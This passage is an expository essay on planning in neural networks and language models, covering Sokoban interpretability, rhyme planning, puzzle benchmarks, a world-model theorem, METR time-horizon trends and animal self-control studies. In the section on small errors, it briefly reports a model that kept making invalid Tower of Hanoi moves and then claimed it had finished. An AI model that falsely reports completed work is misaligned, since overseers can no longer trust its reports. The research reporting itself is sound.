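In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and could predict more than 90% of its box movements 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Its plans were worse than usual when it started circling and improved faster than usual while it circled. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circling disappeared. The network had apparently learned to circle to give itself time to plan.

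Planning also requires comparing possible courses of action, and the evidence for this is weaker. The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once and chose the one with the highest value, though the researchers had little confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of the mechanism. Certain parts of the network store the direction in which a box or the player will move from each square. Learned connections extend these routes one square at a time, matching how each move changes a position, so they form part of a world model. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, and another route can take over. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

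When the researchers repeatedly wiped the parts that store routes, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Wiping the remaining parts reduced it by 11%. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. The network uses a partial model to compare pieces of possible routes. This is close to planning as defined at the start, although the network doesn't search through complete sequences of moves.

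### A part or a matter of degree

An engineer can add tree search to a Go program or remove it, so the mechanism has a threshold by design. The Sokoban networks acquired their planning during training. Bush and colleagues examined one network every million training steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately they could read its plans, the more extra levels it solved when given time to wait before acting. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the benefit from waiting appeared within 70 million steps. The benefit kept growing on hard levels until about 200 million steps but later shrank slightly on medium levels, perhaps because the network had learned when it needed extra computation.

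Planning depth also seems to be a matter of degree in these networks. They had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes on larger boards tended to fade before they were complete. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network could then solve a 40-by-40 level without any new parts.

The results from training are averages over many levels, so they don't rule out a sudden start. The first working connection could form quickly and then take millions of steps to become useful, which would fit Ruthenis's picture of a weak component that gradually gains influence. But this planner can plan only with walls, boxes and targets. Ordinary training can therefore produce a planner that nobody intended, and such a planner can be useful long before it is general.

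## Planning inside language models

Language models learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A plan can help with this, because the right word sometimes depends on what comes later. Someone who says "an" has usually already chosen a noun that begins with a vowel, and a poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" has to lead up to it.

Many models now also plan in writing by setting out steps before they answer. Anyone can read those steps, but researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find out whether it plans without writing anything down.

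### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for plans of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature is a pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end.

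When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" and the words before it changed to fit. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. They injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One couplet about boxes of books, whose first line ended in "delight", ended with shelves of stories "vibrant and green". In the carrot poem, these changes worked only when made at the line break.

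The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The true figure could be higher, because their method misses some features. It gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

The model represented a goal internally and wrote towards it. It also represented two candidate endings at once. The experiments don't show that it compared the lines each ending would lead to, so this is only part of planning as defined at the start.

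### How common such plans are

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, ended the same couplet with "a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found no sign that it had chosen "habit" in advance. They also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and their method couldn't classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. The model was already preparing the "1" that stands for the second item several tokens before writing it. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket too early and the program failed.

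Two later studies seem to disagree about how widespread planning is. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found it in all 23 models tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers changed the models' internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line to match a different rhyme, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. When the researchers then deleted the first line and the final word, the model often still completed the remaining text with the intended rhyme, so the words leading up to the rhyme must have prepared for it.

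*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied a stricter test to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme at the end of the first line changed the last word of the second. But the new words leading up to that rhyme made it no easier to produce than the original words did. The models retained the rhyme but did not build the line toward it. They did better on a simpler task, completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always wrote "a", but the largest usually wrote "an" when the next word required it, partly because a feature for that word, in this case "accountant", was already active.

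Some of the disagreement comes from the tests, but it also matters where a model stores the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. Changing that activity changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models used the last word of the first line directly when they reached the rhyme.

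Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan one kind of task at a time, and Maar and colleagues found that the models use different parts of the network for rhymes and for answers to questions. None of this looks like Ruthenis's universal planner, but all these models are far smaller than the strongest ones, and a larger model could still contain a general planner.

### How many steps a model can plan silently

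*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how deep a plan can go, which rhymes don't show. It uses a puzzle in which several equally long paths lead out from a central point. The model sees a list of the links and the end of one path, and has to name the first stop on that path without writing anything else. The links near the centre don't show which path is the right one, so the model has to trace the whole path.

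A tiny network trained from scratch learned to do this for paths of three steps. GPT-4o, a far larger model, reached five with extra training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few worked examples, with its written reasoning turned off. When models could write out the path, they easily learned to solve puzzles of twenty steps, the longest in the study.

The limit was sharp, since adding one step to the training puzzles could take a model from perfect scores to guessing. But models trained on shorter puzzles could solve some eight-step puzzles, although training directly on puzzles that long had taught models nothing. So the hard part was discovering the method, because a model got no credit for tracing only part of the path. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles managed at least 15 steps. A sharp threshold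 in results can therefore depend on how developers train a network, even if its design stays the same.

### The dispute over puzzles

Most tests of planning let models write out their plans. PlanBench, a 2023 collection of planning tasks, includes puzzles in which a model has to list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. The puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves, yet early language models couldn't solve them reliably. When researchers replaced the meaningful names in the puzzles with random ones, some models solved none. These results persuaded many researchers that language models can't plan. Scores have since risen a lot. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks, including two with disguised names.

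In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a different kind of failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

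On easy puzzles, models that reasoned in writing did no better than versions that answered directly. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds scored zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they could have written much more. In the Tower of Hanoi, the sharp decline came at about eight disks, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

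In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Claude, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, has no solution with six or more pairs, but the researchers had marked every answer at those sizes as a failure. This was a mistake, though it doesn't explain the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes and said that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

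Lawsen also pointed out that the list of moves for a large tower is too long for a model to write. But by his calculation there was room for about 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. He suggested that they chose to stop early, and cited a model that wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. This program is a standard exercise for students and a model may have memorized it, so the result is weak evidence of planning. The original test is also weak evidence against planning, because anyone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can work out each move without any search. A long tower mainly tests whether a model can follow a procedure without slipping.

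### How small errors can look like a collapse

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a slip. A small model given seven disks made 22 correct moves, put a disk on top of a smaller one at move 23, and kept making invalid moves until it reported that it had finished. The first invalid move alone would have given it a score of zero.

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.8% of the time, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of a perfect solution is 78% with seven disks, 60% with eight, 36% with nine, 13% with ten and 2% with eleven. On a graph of scores against disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

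This can't fully explain Apple's results, because it doesn't account for why models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why they failed an 11-move river crossing when they could make a hundred correct moves in the disk puzzle. The right move is much harder to find in the river puzzle. Even so, a sudden drop in scores doesn't by itself show that a model has reached the limit of some mental component.

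### Scores in 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models on much harder tasks than PlanBench's and added newer models in a 2026 revision. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, with up to 477 blocks in the block puzzles, and checked every plan with a program. The models could write out their reasoning but could not use tools. For comparison, the researchers gave conventional planning programs, which search for a solution, up to 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu was the best of these programs.

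| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a familiar puzzle despite the random names, but only in four of the eight types. In the other four, it solved just seven fewer tasks when the names were random.

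GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4.1, and Corrêa and colleagues think this leap probably came from training GPT-5 to reason. It looks like a threshold when only those two models are compared, but other models scored in between, and the only wide gap in these results above GPT-4.1's score is between 20 and 157.

A model can also score high without searching deeply. In the block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works and requires very little looking ahead. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where mistakes are harder to undo, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the conventional program solved 22.

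### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematically what any agent must have learned if it can reach enough different goals. The result assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The rules never change, the agent has at least two possible actions, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent's goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

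Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can work out an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. A researcher tells it to press the button 100 times and to use its first move to bet on whether the door will open more than 50 times. She repeats the offer with 60, 70 and so on. If the robot bets well and stops betting on "more" at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. To bet well, the robot must have learned how often the door opens. The researcher can reconstruct the rules of the robot's world by repeating the test for every action in every state.

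If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, and at most 0.05 for one that can handle 201. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the rules fairly accurately even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent can only partly see, and to less general agents.

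Short-sighted agents, which only have to bring something about with their next action, are exempt because they need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A robot that has to open a door with its next action will press a button if that is its best chance, whether the button works 30% or 90% of the time, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the probability.

This exemption doesn't create a sharp threshold. With two subgoals and P at 0.5, the formula gives an error bound of 0.71, which rules out nothing. The guarantee gradually becomes useful as the agent handles longer sequences.

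Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who held that an intelligent robot could use the world itself instead of an internal model. They show that an agent can't do this if it reliably reaches many different multi-step goals, though an agent with few goals still could. A desert ant finds its way home over hundreds of metres, but nobody can set it many other destinations, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a map.

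*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, from simulators to programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it in an unusually weak sense, requiring only that the agent's behaviour contain information about how its environment works. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and situation would qualify, although it predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. To show that, researchers have to change the model inside the agent and see whether its choices change too, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the word "rabbit".

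## How long a task AI agents can complete

Puzzles and rhymes test planning on a small scale. AI companies are more interested in agents, language models that use tools and carry out whole tasks by themselves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task agents can complete.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

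These lengths come from more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program checked whether each attempt had succeeded.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

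P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

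*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same method to mathematical programming problems, points out that the curve's shape is a convenient choice and doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder tasks.

### What the horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Nearly all the tasks used to measure horizons involve computing, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by large factors, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task.

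The people METR timed were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix some real issues in METR's own code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to less than half an hour of work for someone who knows the project.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each has complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those where the situation kept changing.

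The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The record from 2025 to November 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of the horizons. The table gives these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

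| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

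The last interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR needs many tasks that an agent fails to find the length at which it fails half the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

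The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (confidence interval 166 to 240 days). With the larger collection of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks explains part of this drop, because the older collection gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods.

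*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be biased if METR tended to give harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

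On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a major update in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that task horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. They also found that agents still trail human experts where feedback is slow or unclear.

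*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks that require judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's staff judged. A year earlier, the models' designs fell clearly below METR's standard, but those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 just about met it.

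### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The arithmetic that can make small errors look like a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi can also make steady improvement look like a jump. If every step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the job, the number of steps the agent completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
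|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% therefore goes from nearly always failing at a 500-step job to usually succeeding.

Most errors in real work don't ruin the job if the agent notices them in time. Suppose the agent still makes an error in one step out of a hundred, but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only one step in a thousand now leaves an unrepaired error, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps in a row, instead of 69. Making a tenth as many errors, without repairing any, would produce the same improvement.

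In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a model like this one might explain METR's results. In his account, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, so its success rate has a half-life. If it completes half of all two-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. This may be because longer tasks contain more subtasks and the agent has to get all of them right.

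The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so it predicts that the 50% horizon will be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The measured ratios are higher. METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of more than five. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly eleven. So agents fail at short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts from their success at long ones.

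Experiments by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, also in 2025, suggest that errors aren't independent either. They gave language models both the plan and the facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps. At each turn, a model looked up the numbers that went with certain words and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made almost no mistakes on the first turn. Models also became less accurate as they went on. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it.

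As with the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at long tasks that required no planning. But here, mistakes also led the models to make more mistakes rather than recover.

METR's repeated runs give another reason to doubt that a constant failure rate fully explains agents' failures. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's original horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Even allowing for the tasks' different lengths, Ord's model predicts no more than about 7%, while the observed share was about two-thirds.

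For most of these tasks, then, an agent either can do the task or can't. Perhaps the task needs knowledge or a method that the model lacks, so trying again doesn't help. Each task has a small threshold, but the thresholds are at different levels of ability, so the horizon rises smoothly as agents improve and pass them one after another.

### Could the horizon become unlimited?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, as calling METR's collection the best available benchmark for predicting when very capable AI will arrive. The group has argued that horizons will grow faster than exponentially because each doubling should be easier than the last. Someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year project, whereas going from an hour's work to a day's requires many.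 And if an AI system can eventually do everything people can do, however long the task, its horizon will have no limit, although its ability will still be finite.

The arithmetic is the geometric series that a reader proposed to Ruthenis. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

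If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become unlimited after three years. If each took 5% less, this would take six years, and if the doubling time stayed the same, it would never happen. These cases are hard to tell apart early on because measurements of the horizon are uncertain. After one year, the horizon would have grown 10-fold with a constant doubling time and about 14-fold with doublings that got 10% shorter, while the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end.

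The recovery example shows how a finite ability could produce an unlimited horizon. An agent that corrects 90% of its errors completes 693 steps half the time, and one that corrects 99% completes 6,931. An agent that corrected every error could continue indefinitely. Real agents will find the last few errors hard to correct, because some don't show until much later and others, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

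METR's original data did not support the idea, since METR found that exponential growth fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. β-redex, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), noted that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. The forecast for 2025 was indeed too high, as Claude Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes in November. But the 80% horizon reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in the first half of 2026, only months later than forecast.

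Growth has sped up since the early data. Epoch AI, a research group, dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This could be a single shift from one exponential rate to a faster one, rather than the start of ever-shorter doubling times. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate. Yet he saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and done several much bigger training runs.

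*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) suggests that some apparent acceleration comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that this is roughly true for most lengths, but that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI.

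A model that can do half the tasks at the bottom of this range therefore needs only a little more ability to do half of those at the top. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in that period probably reflects the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

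Under their method, the AI Futures Project's prediction would require tasks to stop getting harder for AI beyond some length, such as a month. A model that reached that level could then do tasks of any length. This threshold in results would come from the tasks, not from a new component in the model. In the data so far, difficulty keeps rising with length beyond 30 minutes, but few of the tasks take longer than a day.

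The doubling time could also shorten because AI speeds up its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, based on 11 weeks that four researchers spent at Anthropic. The researchers concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests had become roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that greater spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

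Small differences in these assumptions lead to very different dates. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50% and thinks people should also prepare for it to take longer.

### What agents do inside AI companies

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that its own staff give them:

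| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work matters more than these differences in length, so an agent does not have a single time horizon for all tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

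In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents complete 80% of real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his comparison, estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

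Part of the gap was to be expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap. His comparison also depends on the benchmark estimates, which extend METR's trend to models too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. If agents at OpenAI complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon is roughly two and a half hours. That is about ten times Naam's 80% figure, whereas the half-life model predicts a ratio of three. The agents evidently fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, which keeps the 80% horizon low even as they get better at longer tasks.

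OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest fast growth. In the simple form of METR's curve, where β is 1, the odds of success on a task of fixed length double whenever the horizon doubles. The odds of completing a two-to-four-hour task rose from 0.30 to 0.85 between March and October, which implies a doubling time of about 4.6 months. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the doubling time is about 3.8 months, close to METR's 3.6. This is a rough calculation from two dates, but it suggests that Naam is right about how far agents' performance on real work lags behind their test results and may be wrong about how fast that performance is improving.

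Neither calculation accounts for changes in what people ask agents to do. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

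### Planning, persistence and correcting errors

METR's typical debugging task may need little planning. The agent runs the program, reads the error message, tries a fix and runs the program again. The error messages guide it much as road signs guide the driver in the strange town. If it remembers what it has already tried and doesn't give up, an agent can make a lot of progress by responding well to each message, as Brooks's robots did by responding to what they could see.

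Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 from 2023 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model from the following year. The clearest improvement was in dealing with mistakes. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which caused 16 of its failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's. Poor planning or a poor choice of tool caused only 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved the easier ones.

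Planning should matter more when nothing tells the agent how it is doing. Someone designing a new test of AI gets no error message if the test is uninformative, so she has to imagine how it would go. METR found agents weaker than experts at this kind of work. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI still have trouble with planning experiments and research judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the company's earlier data from January to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They may have given the agents the prompting that Shallice and Burgess's patients lacked on their shopping trip.

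The line between planning and correcting errors isn't sharp, though. To notice a mistake that produces no error message, an agent has to predict what should have happened, which requires some sort of world model. To choose between two repairs, it may have to compare their likely results. An agent that debugs well probably does a lot of short-range planning, one repair at a time.

When Kwa and colleagues divided their longer tasks into messier and tidier halves, agents did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both. If messy work needed a component that agents lack, their results on it should have stayed flat while their results on tidy tasks improved. The comparison ended in early 2025 and covered only tasks that a program could score. Designing tests of AI is a harder case, but there too the models went from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.

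## Ranking animals, people and machines on one scale

Anyone who claims there is a gap between humans and other animals, or between people and machines, needs a scale to measure it on. METR's time horizon works only for systems that can attempt software tasks, so comparing a chimpanzee with a coyote or a company requires a much broader scale.

### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, most of them primates. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food out of an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The researchers then swapped in a transparent tube for ten trials, and the animal failed a trial if it reached straight for the food and hit the side. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in the same container three times, then watched the experimenter move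 the food to another container. It had only one trial, and passed if it searched the new container.

Species with larger brains generally did better. Brain volume explained about half of the variation in species' scores on the cylinder task, while brain size relative to body size explained much less. The A-not-B results fitted this pattern poorly because Asian elephants, which had the largest brains in the study, scored lowest.

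New Caledonian crows fall inside an apparent gap in the best cylinder scores. In earlier tests, chimpanzees scored 100%, and orangutans, capuchin monkeys, bonobos, coyotes and gorillas all scored at least 94%. Rhesus macaques came next with 80%, just ahead of dogs, wolves and scrub-jays. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) then tested three more birds in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. New Caledonian crows scored 92%, jackdaws scored 97%, and ravens scored 100%, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's.

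The gap also depends on the test. A harder test might have revealed differences among the apes that scored close to 100%, and more practice might have brought other species closer to them. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of the bird species in the original study improved over their ten trials, possibly because they were learning about transparent surfaces, which the ravens, crows and jackdaws had already encountered.

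MacLean and colleagues used the scores to estimate how self-control had evolved, and inferred that it improved gradually in the lineage leading to apes. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the same data and found a sharp division on the A-not-B task, where only monkeys and apes did better than chance. They take this as support for a proposal that self-control depends on the frontal pole, a brain region that only monkeys, apes and humans have. That would be a threshold in the mechanism behind self-control, but on the cylinder task they found no significant difference between the major groups of animals.

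The evidence for the division is thin. Only four bird species were tested on the A-not-B task, and Kabadayi and colleagues cite a study in which New Caledonian crows did better at it after training in following human hands. Each animal also had only one trial, so a species' score of 50% could mean either that all the animals were guessing or that some understood the task and others didn't.

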